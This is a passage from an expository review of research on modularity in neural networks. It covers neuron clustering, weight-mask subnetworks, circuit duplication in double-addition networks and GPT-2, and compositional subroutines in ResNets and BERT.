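| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.15–1.56 | 0.68–0.96 | 1.00–2.67 | 0.87–1.38 | 0.97–2.12 | 0.97–1.12 |
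| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.66–2.54 | 1.06–1.21 | 1.72–1.90 | 1.04–1.08 | 0.49–0.70 | 0.98–1.19 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | – | – | 1.87–2.23 | 1.05–1.10 | – | 0.98–1.10 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.29–1.42 | 0.93–0.98 | – | – | 0.92–1.13 | – |

Clusters are important more often than chance would predict. The Fisher statistic for importance was significantly high in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and clustering method. But the effect measure for the typical cluster exceeded 1 by more than two standard errors in only five combinations, four of them in VGG-16, and was below 1 in 13 others.

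VGG-16 had the strongest results for importance. But when Filan and colleagues divided the same kind of network into 12 clusters, about two thirds of an average cluster's connection weight went to other clusters. Removing a cluster can therefore do unusual damage even when it is poorly separated from the rest of the network.

The visualization score was significantly high in 15 of 20 combinations. The exceptions were all four clusterings of the small convolutional networks and one clustering of the CIFAR-10 networks. In plain dense networks, scores were at most about 5 percent above those of random groups. *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, a workshop version of the study by Casper, Hod and colleagues, describes image classifiers as "often highly clusterable and locally specialized", which somewhat overstates the results for dense networks.

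The clusters show almost no coherence with respect to class labels. The Fisher statistic was significant in 2 of 20 combinations for the class range and 4 of 20 for output entropy. The effect measure for the class range was below 1 in all 20, so removing a typical cluster did damage more evenly across classes than removing a random group did. Doing less damage overall would also narrow the range, but that can't explain the VGG-16 result, because removing clusters there did more damage than removing random groups.

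A group of neurons can be specialized and still affect several classes. A group that detects wheels would help the network recognize cars, trucks and bicycles, so we shouldn't expect a module in the middle of a network to serve only one class.

The clearest example of an identifiable role comes from dense networks trained to add two digits shown side by side. Almost all clusters in the first hidden layer responded mainly to one half of the image, while random groups of neurons showed much less preference for a side. This role is modest, because we can know which half a neuron responds to without knowing what it computes.

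### Weights or activations?

Hod and colleagues found no clear overall difference in how well weights and activations reveal specialization, although activations might be expected to do better because they depend on the data. Weight clusters had higher Fisher statistics for importance in the dense networks (2.13 and 2.05, against 1.46 and 1.69) and in VGG-16, while activation clusters did better in the small convolutional networks. Results for the CIFAR-10 networks were similar with 8, 12 or 16 clusters.

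In the CIFAR-10 networks, the effect measure for the visualization score was 1.33 and 1.38 for activation clusters, meaning they scored about twice as high as random groups, but only 0.87 and 1.01 for weight clusters. Some of this difference may be circular, because neurons grouped by activations that rise and fall together would be expected to respond to the same image.

### What importance and coherence miss

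An accuracy drop shows that a group matters, but not why. Zeroing a group that serves five unrelated sub-tasks would cause a large drop too. Zeroing can also cause the artificial disruptions mentioned earlier. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) makes this criticism of experiments that removed supposed "language neurons" from language models, where the damage may only show that the experimenters found neurons with unusually large activations. The 19 random groups don't rule this out, because they match a cluster's size and layer but not the strength of its connections or activity.

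The visualization score sums the absolute values of activations before the ReLU, so a neuron that an image strongly suppresses counts as excited, even though it outputs zero to the next layer.

A coherent group may also be only a fragment of a mechanism. Ten neurons that detect the same curve are coherent, but the neurons that use their output may be outside the group, and other neurons may detect the curve too. Splitting the clusters by layer makes this more likely, because a calculation usually runs through several layers. Hod and colleagues never removed a multi-layer cluster as a whole. They also never silenced everything outside a cluster to test whether it could do its job alone.

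Conversely, a complete mechanism may not be coherent. Hod and colleagues describe a layer of 100 neurons, one for each pair of digits, to show that their networks could add two digits and keep the last digit of the sum. Each neuron has a weight of 1 from each of its two digits and a bias of −1, so it fires only when both are present. Together, the neurons identify every pair, and one further set of weights gives the answer. But no two neurons fire for the same pair, so a coherence test would find no common feature.

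Hod and colleagues accept that their two measures may be weak evidence that a group has a role people could understand. They recommend using the method to screen for groups worth examining more closely, and note that it doesn't identify a group's sub-task or how groups relate to one another.

### Same inputs or same effects?

A cluster should contain neurons that do the same job, but that can mean that they fire for similar inputs or that they have similar effects on the output. For example, two neurons might both detect a horizontal bar at the top of a digit, but one raises the score for 7 and the other raises the score for 5.

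In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) tested whether this distinction changes the clusters. They trained 270 small dense networks on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons and a different strength or type of regularization, and kept the 249 that classified at least 80 percent of test images correctly. They scored every pair of neurons within a layer in four ways.

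- Covariance: how strongly the two neurons' activations vary together across images.
- Input sensitivity: whether the same small changes to the pixels affect both neurons.
- Output sensitivity: whether changing either neuron shifts the ten class scores in the same pattern.
- Interaction in the error: how much changing one neuron alters the error's sensitivity to the other, given by the second derivative ∂²L/∂h_i∂h_j, where L is the error and h_i is the activation of neuron i.

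Covariance and input sensitivity are "upstream" measures, and the other two are "downstream". Each of the four also has a normalized version, for a total of eight. For each measure, Lange and colleagues chose the clusters that maximized the modularity index Q.

Upstream measures mostly agreed about which neurons belonged together, and so did downstream measures, but there was little agreement between the two families. Lange and colleagues had expected all eight measures to give broadly consistent results.

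They also analysed 500 untrained networks. Much of the agreement among downstream measures existed before training, so it is weak evidence of what the networks had learned. Agreement among upstream measures appeared only with training, and was weak unless regularization was fairly strong. Training only slightly narrowed the gap between the upstream and downstream families of measures.

These results help to explain the pattern Hod and colleagues found. The visualization score is an upstream measure, while the class range measures effects on the output. If neurons that respond to similar inputs don't generally have similar effects, a cluster can easily do well on one measure and badly on the other. By contrast, the three measures of specialization that Béna and Goodman used broadly agreed with one another, but their network had two halves with separate inputs, all known from the start.

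### Clusters of copies

Dropout raised Q far more than L1 or L2 regularization did and hardly changed the number of clusters, although Lange and colleagues had predicted that it would reduce modularity. They conclude that dropout turns the neurons within each cluster into near-copies of one another, perhaps so that one can replace another that is switched off. This may also explain why dropout made weights more clusterable in Filan and colleagues' experiments.

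A cluster of copies of one neuron would pass both of Hod and colleagues' tests, even though it might do no more than a single neuron could. It would count as coherent because one image excites all the copies. It would count as important because removing it removes every copy, whereas removing a random group of the same size would leave some of them working.

Hod and colleagues give two reasons to think that copies don't fully explain their results. First, activation clustering should find copies better than weight clustering does, but it didn't reliably give more important or coherent clusters. That holds across their networks as a whole, but in the CIFAR-10 networks they trained with dropout, activation clusters were far more coherent, as one would expect from copies. Second, CIFAR-10 networks trained without regularization, which should contain fewer copies, still scored well on many measures.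 This is hard to assess because the paper prints identical numbers for these networks in its removal and visualization tables, so at least one set is probably a mistake.

### Later comparisons of structure and function

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, compared weight clusters with activation clusters in small agents that move around a grid. They measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for chance and 1 for identical groupings. The index rose as they strengthened a training penalty on long connections, which encourages separate groups. Some of the agreement results from the procedure itself, because it merged weight clusters partly to raise this index.

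Disabling individual clusters supports the idea that each does one job. In one network, setting every parameter in a cluster to −50 reduced up and down movements by 95 percent. In a network with a weaker penalty, disabling one cluster reduced up and down movements by 91 percent, but disabling the other reduced left and right movements by only 42 percent.

Connections and activity match much less well in language models not trained to be modular. *Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured two things for pairs of attention heads, the units that make up a transformer's attention layers: how strongly the directions the earlier head writes to line up with those the later head reads from, and how closely the two heads' activity levels were correlated over a large body of text. The correlation between these two measures was −0.03 in GPT-2 Small, 0.00 in Pythia-160M and 0.075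 in Llama-3.1-8B.

These averages hide differences between layers. In Pythia-160M, the correlation reached 0.40 in the early layers but was −0.07 in the late layers. In GPT-2 Small, it was 0.20 in both the middle and late layers. Strong connections may therefore be a reasonable guide to joint activity in some parts of a network but useless in others.

Li and colleagues also clustered the heads of GPT-2 Small by activity alone and compared the clusters with a known circuit, a set of 26 heads that work out who receives something in a sentence. Earlier researchers had assigned these heads seven roles by intervening on them. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the clusters matched the roles at 0.37 to 0.41, compared with about 0.17 with shuffled role labels and 0.05 for a network with random weights. Activity therefore carries some information about roles, but the clusters alone would not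 have been enough to recover the circuit.

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, tested function by retraining components. They grouped the components of three Llama-family models by the skills each component mattered for. The groups had distinct mixtures of skills, but retraining only the group associated with a skill gave no clear accuracy advantage over retraining a random set of components of the same size. Retraining everything worked best. Retraining gives weaker evidence of function than removing components does, because a component can be good at learning a skill without having performed it before.

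Forcing weights into clusters doesn't guarantee that each cluster will have a role either. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) found that forcing clusters lowered accuracy and that the resulting clusters did not take on meaningful tasks.

The trouble may be the use of whole neurons as units. Saha and colleagues looked for separate groups of neurons for content and style in Swin-Base, an image model, using pictures of the same scenes in many artistic styles. For each picture, they found its nearest neighbours according to each group and counted how many shared its style or its content. Even the best division of the neurons barely separated the two. The style group found only 1.1 times as many style matches as the content group, and the content group found only 1.02 times as many content matches as the style group. When they allowed linear combinations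 of neurons, these ratios rose to 16.1 and 5.3, a separation that no method assigning each neuron to one cluster could have found. They did not remove these combinations to see what failed, so the result shows where the information is but not which parts the model depends on.

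## Weight masks and the failure to reuse an addition circuit

Researchers can examine individual weights if whole neurons are too coarse a unit for separating functions. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) compares neurons to wires, because two computations can pass through the same neuron while using different weights. In an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it remembers, a gate can respond to the current input through one set of weights and to the network's memory through another. Someone who looked only at neurons would mistake these for a single mechanism.

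Csordás and colleagues also start from a function instead of a structure. They choose something the network can do, such as adding two numbers, and look for the weights it needs to do it. They therefore know what each subnetwork does, but the method can't find functions they didn't choose in advance.

They use it to measure two properties. Specialization means that different functions use different weights. Reuse means that the same function uses the same weights wherever the network needs it.

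### Training a mask

A mask assigns a zero to each weight to be deleted and a one to each weight to be kept. The procedure has six steps.

1. Train the network on the whole task, then freeze its weights.
2. Collect examples that require only the function of interest.
3. Give each weight w_i an adjustable number l_i, called a logit. The weight stays in the network with probability σ(l_i) = 1/(1 + e^(−l_i)), which starts at 0.9 for every weight.
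4. Draw a random mask from these probabilities, multiply the weights by it, and measure the error on the examples.
5. Adjust the logits by gradient descent to lower the error plus a penalty, α Σ l_i, which pushes every logit down. Repeat from step 4.
6. At the end, keep the weights whose probability is above 0.5 and set the rest to zero.

Step 5 has a difficulty: a mask entry jumps between 0 and 1, so it has no useful gradient. Csordás and colleagues solve this with a Gumbel-sigmoid. They draw two random numbers, U₁ and U₂, evenly between 0 and 1 and compute

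s_i = σ((l_i − log(log U₁ / log U₂))/τ).

This is a smooth function of l_i, and it exceeds 0.5 with probability σ(l_i), whatever the temperature τ. The network then uses 1 if s_i is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, but the gradient is calculated as if it had used s_i itself. This trick is called a straight-through estimator.

A mask with values between 0 and 1 could build a new function by rescaling the weights, whereas a binary mask can only keep or delete them. Deletion alone can sometimes create a function too.

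The mask loses essential weights if the penalty strength α is too high, but if α is too low, it keeps weights that the function doesn't need, and two functions seem to share more weights than they do. Csordás and colleagues set α by training a mask on the whole task, raising α until accuracy begins to fall, and then lowering it until the network regains, for example, 95 percent of its original accuracy.

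### Measuring overlap

They compare the masks for two functions with two measures. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of weights the masks share by the number in at least one mask. Intersection over minimum (IoMin) divides the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller mask.

Suppose addition needs 100 weights, multiplication needs 380, and 80 weights are in both masks. The IoU is 80/400 = 0.2, which suggests the functions are mostly separate. The IoMin is 80/100 = 0.8, because most of the addition weights also serve multiplication. Even if multiplication used every addition weight, the IoU would be only 100/380 ≈ 0.26.

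Csordás and colleagues rely more on the accuracy of masked networks than on the overlap between masks, since it is rarely clear how much overlap to expect. They test a mask trained for one function on another function. They also invert masks, deleting the weights that a function needs and testing what the remaining network can do.

The masks are fairly stable across runs. Two masks trained for the same pair of CIFAR-10 classes in the same network had an average IoU of 93 percent. But the researchers point out that different runs may find different solutions if a network contains several interchangeable ones.

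### Addition and multiplication

To test specialization, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply two numbers from 0 to 99 and output the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output neurons, and an extra input specified which operation to perform. One network was dense, with five layers of 2,000 neurons, and the other was an LSTM.

The two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, which partly explains the low IoU. With only its addition weights, the dense network added perfectly but never multiplied correctly, and it tended to add when given multiplication problems.

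The networks specialized to some degree, but deleting the weights for one operation badly damaged the other in most cases. Without the addition weights, the dense network still multiplied correctly 69 percent of the time, but the LSTM only 6 percent. Without the multiplication weights, accuracy on addition fell to 20 percent in the dense network and 1 percent in the LSTM.

### Learning the same sum twice

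The double-addition task tests whether a network reuses a circuit. The network receives four numbers, a, b, c and d, and has to output a + b and c + d, again keeping only the last two digits of each sum. Each sum has its own input and output neurons. Both sums follow the same rule and use the same range of numbers, so one addition circuit could compute both.

A dense network can't compute two sums with one circuit at once, so Csordás and colleagues gave it one pair of numbers at a time and set the other inputs to zero. The LSTM processes its input over several steps, so it could compute the sums one after the other with the same circuit. The researchers tested one version that received both pairs throughout and another that received them in sequence.

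All the networks learned both sums almost perfectly. The researchers then deleted the weights needed for one sum and tested the networks on both. In a second version, they deleted those weights only from the hidden layers and kept the input and output connections needed for the full task. Random guessing would be correct 1 percent of the time.

| Network | Deleted from | Without the weights for a + b: accuracy on a + b / c + d | Without the weights for c + d: accuracy on a + b / c + d |
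|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | all layers | 20% / 94% | 92% / 21% |
| LSTM, both pairs together | all layers | 2% / 100% | 99% / 2% |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | all layers | 4% / 96% | 99% / 3% |
| Dense | hidden layers | 7% / 62% | 63% / 8% |
| LSTM, both pairs together | hidden layers | 16% / 97% | 99% / 16% |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | hidden layers | 25% / 94% | 76% / 42% |

Deleting the circuit for one sum left the other sum mostly intact. Deletion would have ruined both if the networks had reused one addition circuit, so training had produced the same function twice. The result is clearest for the LSTM that saw both pairs together. In the dense network, the other sum fell to about 62 percent in the hidden-layer test, so its two circuits were not fully independent.

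A control experiment shows that the method can detect sharing. Csordás and colleagues took a trained dense network and copied the input and output weights of one pair over those of the other, so that the hidden layers received both pairs in the same form. The masks then overlapped almost completely in the hidden layers, which also shows that a single circuit could compute both sums.

There may have been more than two copies. When the researchers deleted one sum's weights from the hidden layers but left the input and output layers intact, accuracy was around 90 percent on both sums. They suggest that the network contains an "ensemble of subnetworks" that can each solve the problem, but they don't know why the extra ones work only with all the input and output connections in place.

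Oddly, weight sharing seems to depend more on where information enters and leaves the network than on which operation the network performs. Addition and multiplication shared many weights in the layers where they used the same inputs and outputs, but two identical additions with separate inputs and outputs shared few weights anywhere.

Permuted MNIST gave a similar result with images. Each task scrambles the pixels of handwritten digits in a different fixed way, so a network could learn a new first layer for each task and reuse everything after it. Csordás and colleagues trained one network on 11 such tasks in turn, freezing the weights each task used but always leaving the first layer free to change. While free weights were available, the tasks still shared less than 20 percent of their weights. Sharing rose when a layer ran out of free weights, and also when the researchers initially set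 each new mask to strongly favor old weights.

### Weights that serve particular cases

SCAN tests whether a network can apply familiar rules to new combinations. The network translates commands into moves, such as "jump twice" into JUMP JUMP. In one version, the training set contains "jump" only on its own and other verbs in combinations, and the test set contains "jump" in combinations. In another, the test commands are longer than the training commands.

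Networks trained on these restricted sets were already known to do badly. They might learn the rules but fail to identify "jump" as a verb like the others, or they might never learn general rules at all. To tell these explanations apart, Csordás and colleagues first trained an LSTM and a small transformer on the full range of commands. They then trained a mask on a restricted set and tested the remaining subnetwork on the combinations missing from that set.

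Accuracy fell sharply on the missing combinations. If the network translated "jump twice" by applying a rule for "twice" to the meaning of "jump", the weights for "jump" and "walk twice" should have been enough. In the LSTM, the mask had deleted almost half of the output weights for JUMP. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the network had learned patterns that determine when it outputs JUMP, rather than a reusable rule.

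This conclusion is less secure than the one about double addition. Mask training deletes any weights that its examples don't require, and "jump" alone may need only some of the weights that a general rule uses. The subnetworks also did much better than networks trained only on the restricted sets, so they had kept something general.

The same pattern appeared in a transformer trained on five kinds of problem from the Mathematics Dataset, a collection of school exercises. Masks trained on easy problems lost accuracy on hard ones that follow the same rules. The size of the loss is difficult to interpret because the hard set includes some easy problems.

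In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, they trained masks on nine of the ten classes, then tested the masked networks on the missing class. They kept the connections to that class's output, so any drop in its accuracy would come from weights removed in earlier layers. Accuracy on the missing class dropped by 40 to 60 percent in a small convolutional network and by almost 100 percent in the much deeper ResNet-110, while accuracy on the other classes changed little. Without its "airplane" weights, the small network often labelled airplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds.

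Hod and colleagues had found that deleting a cluster did roughly even damage across classes. That finding is compatible with the mask results, because the weights used for one class may be scattered over many clusters. But some of the class-specific effect may come from how the masks were trained. When the training data contains no cats, a mask can improve accuracy by removing weights that make the network mistake dogs for cats, and removing the "cat" weights did improve accuracy on dogs.

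### Is routing the obstacle?

Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks fail to reuse circuits because routing is hard to learn. To use the circuit for a + b on c and d, a network has to deliver c and d in the form that the circuit takes as input, then carry the answer to a different output. In a standard network, the same weights both move information and transform it, and nothing in training favors moving it unchanged.

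The control experiment fits this explanation, since one circuit could compute both sums once the researchers matched the input and output weights by hand. Similarly, Shi and colleagues extracted subnetworks for addition and multiplication from their five-rule network and chained them to compute a(a + b) without retraining. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the chain was at least as accurate as the full network. But they did the routing themselves, by converting the addition subnetwork's output into the format of an ordinary input.

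A more direct test is to build routing into the network. In *Block-Operations*, Dietz and Klakow (2024) divided activations into blocks and added a component that can copy a block to another position unchanged. They trained networks on a variant of double addition, with every combination of digits for the first pair but only some for the second. A network that reused its addition circuit would handle the missing combinations. Plain dense networks always scored 0 percent on them, while networks with the routing component averaged 20.5 percent, and 25 of 240 reached 100 percent. For the best designs, 9 of 12 networks reached 100 percent. Part of the advantage came from how the component handles operations where order doesn't matter, such as addition.

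In *The Neural Data Router*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) tested routing separately from weight sharing. Their baseline transformers used the same weights in every layer, so any operation was available at every step. The models had to apply a chain of functions to a symbol, with up to five functions in training and nine or ten in testing. The basic transformer scored 12 or 13 percent, depending on the order in which it read the chain. Adding a gate that lets information skip a layer unchanged, and a form of attention that favours the nearest match, raised accuracy to 100 percent in both orders. On nested arithmetic, it rose from 47 to 98 percent.

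These results make routing a plausible obstacle to reuse, but spare capacity probably matters too. A large network loses nothing by learning addition twice, and in permuted MNIST, sharing appeared once the network had no spare capacity. The low reuse rate in Dietz and Klakow's experiment also suggests that a network that can route information won't necessarily do so.

### Generalization now

The 2020 experiments used small networks, each trained for one task, and their failures on SCAN do not extend to later language models. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) reports that a version of GPT-3 scored 16.7 percent on a SCAN test with an ordinary prompt and 99.7 percent with better prompting. One such method, from *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), uses prompts with 8 examples of how to split a long command into short ones and 14 of how to translate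 commands into moves.

With this method, the model writes down partial results and reads them back, so the same weights process each piece. This replaces the routing that the small networks failed to learn. High accuracy with this method therefore doesn't show that the model reuses circuits within a single pass.

Small models trained for such tasks still generalize unevenly. In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) studied a transformer trained on many invented grammars to work out new rules from examples. It scored 95.2 percent on the standard benchmark, but its accuracy fell from 98.4 percent on inputs of two symbols to 64.5 percent on inputs of eight, a length it had seen in training. It could also apply two rules correctly on their own but fail to chain them.

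Larger models and different training help but don't remove the problem. *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (2026) reports that the larger of its seven models solved 71 to 80 percent of ordinary test problems, but far fewer on a new test of systematic generalization. As capacity increased, the widest gap shifted to longer problems. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning beat ordinary fine-tuning on SCAN's length test, but accuracy still declined as outputs grew longer. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) reports that more varied training examples also help transformers generalize, although results differ greatly between training runs.

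Accuracy doesn't show whether a model reuses its circuits. The double-addition networks were almost perfect on both sums but had separate circuits for them. Willkomm and colleagues also treat a model's internal computations as a separate and stronger level of evidence, which their own tests do not provide. Newer models may well reuse circuits, and there are signs of it in some experiments, but researchers have to examine the models' internal computations to find out.

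### Finding one copy does not find them all

Duplicated functions are a problem for anyone who inspects or edits a network. If an investigator deletes the LSTM's weights for a + b, accuracy on that sum falls from 100 to 2 percent, but the network still adds c and d perfectly. An investigator who tested only a + b could wrongly conclude that the network can no longer add. A learned search could survive deletion in the same way if training had produced a separate copy for inputs the investigator didn't test.

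Language models contain redundancy too, though not always as exact copies. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Gumbel-sigmoid masks on the connections between components of GPT-2, using the task of identifying who receives something in a sentence. They penalized masks for reusing connections from an earlier mask. Two masks, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each gave 100 percent accuracy when everything else was set to zero, but they shared only 96 connections, an IoU of 4.1 percent.

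Unlike the two addition circuits, these two subgraphs are not independent. Deleting either one left the rest of the model at about 46 percent accuracy, no better than guessing between two names, even though nearly all of the other subgraph remained. Both may depend on a few shared connections.

Chen and colleagues found a set of three connections that many of their subgraphs relied on. Deleting any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher, but deleting any two reduced it to about 31 percent. An investigator who deleted one connection at a time would have concluded that none of the three mattered.

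Low overlap alone is weak evidence of duplication. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but in every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most word groups were enough for at least 99 percent of the performance. The double-addition result is stronger evidence because it depends on what the network could still do after weights were deleted, not on how much the masks differed.

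Researchers can look for copies of a circuit by deleting it and running the search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this in four models with circuits that distinguish living from non-living things, and the second search found no strong, compact replacement. So not every function has a spare copy, although this test could miss one spread thinly over many connections. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) warn that methods that split a model's weights into components have a similar problem. If several mechanisms do the same job, the analysis may miss some of them because a few can be enough to reproduce the behaviour.

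## Compositional tasks split into subroutines

The double-addition networks had to perform one function in two places, and they learned it twice. Other tasks have two different parts. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) call a network structurally compositional to the extent that it breaks such a task into subroutines and carries out each in its own subnetwork. A network could instead compare each input with stored templates of whole examples, without computing the parts separately.

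A network can split a compositional task into subroutines and still make mistakes. Lepori and colleagues point out that a system that represents colour and shape separately might still call a blue circle red if it treats blue as rare.

### The odd-one-out task

In the main example, the network sees four images, each containing two shapes. In three of them, one shape is inside the other and touches it. The fourth breaks this rule, and the network has to find it. The network converts each image into a vector and picks the image whose vector is least similar to the others. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

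The rule joins two subroutines, Inside and Contact. The test for Inside works as follows.

1. Train a network on the joint rule. The odd image may fail either condition or both.
2. Freeze the weights and learn a mask for Inside, using examples in which only the odd image lacks a shape inside another. Contact is irrelevant to the answer.
3. Test the resulting subnetwork on two sets of examples. In one set, the odd image fails only Inside. In the other, it fails only Contact.
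4. Delete the subnetwork from the full network and run the same two tests on what remains.

The score is the difference in accuracy between the two sets. The two hypotheses predict different patterns.

| Hypothesis | Inside subnetwork alone | Network without the Inside subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Separate subroutines | Better on Inside than on Contact | Better on Contact than on Inside |
| One entangled solution | Equally good on both | Equally poor on both |

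### Results by task

Lepori and colleagues used three visual rules, each combining two of Inside, Contact and Number (whether an image contains the required number of shapes). For each rule, they trained three copies of ResNet50, a convolutional network, and three of a wider version, Wide ResNet50. They also trained BERT-Small, a four-layer language model, to pick the odd one out of four sentences. One language rule required the subject and verb to be both singular or both plural. The other required the same of a noun and a pronoun such as "himself" or "themselves".

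When tested alone, the subnetworks did significantly better on their own subroutine in all 16 combinations of network type, rule and subroutine. Deleting them gave weaker results. The table shows where deletion selectively harmed the target subroutine at the 5 percent significance level.

| Network | Rule | Selective harm | No significant selective harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Inside and Contact | – | Inside, Contact |
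| ResNet50 | Inside and Number | Inside, Number | – |
| ResNet50 | Number and Contact | Contact | Number |
| Wide ResNet50 | Inside and Contact | Contact | Inside |
| Wide ResNet50 | Inside and Number | – | Inside, Number |
| Wide ResNet50 | Number and Contact | Contact | Number |
| BERT-Small | Subject and verb | Subject | Verb |
| BERT-Small | Noun and pronoun | Noun, pronoun | – |

That is 8 of 16, and with so few networks per test, the other eight don't prove that the subroutines were entangled. Still, ResNet50 failed the deletion test for both halves of the Inside-Contact rule, which the paper uses to illustrate the idea. One of the three ResNet50s never learned that rule properly, reaching only 75.9 percent.

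For the Number-Contact rule, Lepori and colleagues suggest that ResNet50 handles Contact in a small, modular subnetwork and Number more diffusely. The mask sizes don't fit this suggestion well. In two of the three networks, the Contact masks kept 31 to 42 percent of the weights they covered, while the Number masks kept less than 3 percent. The masks were trained with different settings, so their sizes may be a poor guide to how much of the network each subroutine needs.

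The separation also applies mostly to later layers. Of the 54 ResNet50 masks, 48 left the first two of the network's four stages intact, so both subroutines could use everything computed there.

The vision transformer ViT never learned the tasks. Its best accuracy was 46 percent on Inside-Contact, 54 percent on Inside-Number and 86 percent on Number-Contact, and Lepori and colleagues left it out of the analysis.

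When BERT-Small was pretrained on general text, deletion more reliably harmed one subroutine and spared the other, and results varied less between runs. Some masks kept very few weights, such as the mask for a singular subject in one pretrained network, which kept about 8,500 of 12.8 million. But two of the three pretrained networks reached only about 65 percent on the singular noun-pronoun rule. Pretraining ResNet50 on unlabelled images from the tasks brought no clear benefit.

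### Did the mask create the subnetwork?

Training a mask is a form of optimization that selects from millions of weights, so it might assemble an Inside detector that the network never used. This is a serious possibility because mask training can find working subnetworks even in networks with random weights.

The deletion test is the main safeguard, because mask training rewards the subnetwork for detecting Inside regardless of what the remaining weights can do. If the mask had built a detector from weights that the network used for other purposes, there would be no particular reason to expect deleting them to harm Inside more than Contact.

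Lepori and colleagues also trained masks on untrained copies of ResNet50 and BERT-Small, and again found subnetworks that performed the target subroutine better than the other one. For ResNet50, the trained and untrained networks' scores on this test did not differ significantly for any subroutine. A subnetwork that works alone is therefore weak evidence about how the original network solves the task.

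Deletion separated trained from untrained networks more clearly. Untrained ResNet50s fell to chance on both subroutines, and untrained BERT-Smalls often did better on the subroutine whose subnetwork had been deleted, the reverse of the predicted pattern. The trained networks differed significantly from the untrained ones in 7 of 10 comparisons. In six of those seven, deletion had also caused significant selective harm in the trained network, the exception being the verb subroutine.

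The control has a weakness, however, because the mask settings were tuned only on trained networks. For each trained network and subroutine, Lepori and colleagues tried 24 combinations of settings. Among those whose subnetworks worked well enough, they kept the one that caused the most selective harm on a separate set of examples. They then reused these settings for the untrained networks, which therefore got one attempt rather than the best of 24. Because of this selection, the main results are also closer to a best case for separability than to a typical one.

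Other checks support the use of masks. Lepori and colleagues got similar results after pruning the three ResNet50s trained on Number-Contact, which left fewer spare weights for building a subnetwork. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) masked activations instead of weights in small transformers compiled from short programs. They knew which neurons each program used, and the masks recovered all of them. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) reports that a mask-based method reached the same results as a method that intervenes on activation vectors.

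Masks are less consistent in networks that learn their own solutions. Chen and colleagues trained masks on GPT-2 from 20 random starting points and got different results even without a penalty on overlap. The masks kept 987 connections on average and were almost perfectly accurate, but of the 6,560 connections that appeared in at least one mask, only 20 appeared in every mask. With another mask method, training masks to match GPT-2's full output distribution, rather than just produce the right answer, raised the lowest overlap between two runs from 6 to 34 percent.

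Masks also varied in one of Lepori and colleagues' clearest successes, a ResNet50 trained on Inside-Number. Three masks for Number overlapped by only 13 to 52 percent, depending on the layer, while three masks for Inside overlapped by at least 96 percent in every layer.

### Splitting a task is easier than reusing a part

These results are consistent with the double-addition experiment. The Inside and Contact detectors perform different functions on the same images, and both feed into one decision, so the network doesn't face the routing problem that sharing an addition circuit would have posed.

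Lepori and colleagues also used larger networks than Csordás and colleagues, trained masks without random sampling, and chose settings that favoured separation. They looked for subroutines directly, and they note that Csordás and colleagues had not searched their SCAN networks for a general "repeat" operation.

Standard transformers have a further obstacle to reuse. To answer "Who is Bob's mother's boss?", a person can look up Bob's mother and then use the same store of facts to look up her boss. But as Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) point out in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, a transformer passes information through its layers in one direction. After identifying the mother, it can't go back to the layer it used, so it may need a second copy of the facts in a later layer.

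One study tested whether small transformers reuse a single lookup table for both steps of a two-step question by measuring how much information they had to store. With N people and R relations, one table takes about NR log₂N bits. Two copies take twice as much, and memorizing every two-step answer separately takes R times as much as one table. The main data had 17 relations, so the three amounts are far apart. If a transformer can store about 2 bits per weight, the results fit two copies best. When the models wrote out the intermediate answer, the results suggested that they had learned each fact only once.

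Johnston and colleagues don't consider the evidence conclusive, and their probes failed to find the intermediate answer inside the models. But *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) supports the explanation. When the lower and upper four layers of a transformer had to share weights, the model could use a fact in the second step even if that fact had appeared only by itself in training.

The same constraint could affect learned search. A network that looks several moves ahead has to apply its knowledge of what a move does for each move. In a single pass through a standard transformer, that might require copies of the knowledge at several depths, which would make the search hard to confine to one block. But depth can't fully explain failures of reuse, because the double-addition LSTM applied the same weights at every step and still learned two circuits.

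### Reuse across tasks in transformers

Different tasks can use the same parts of a network, each in its own forward pass. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared how GPT2-Medium identifies who receives something in a sentence with how it names the colour of one of three objects described in the prompt.

Each circuit was traced by replacing one attention head's output with its output on a different prompt and letting the change reach only chosen later parts of the model. In both tasks, early heads detect a repeated word and late "mover" heads copy the answer. The middle step differs. In the name task, "inhibition" heads keep the mover heads from attending to one of the names, while in the colour task, other heads pass them information about which object the question is about. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 were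 common to both circuits.

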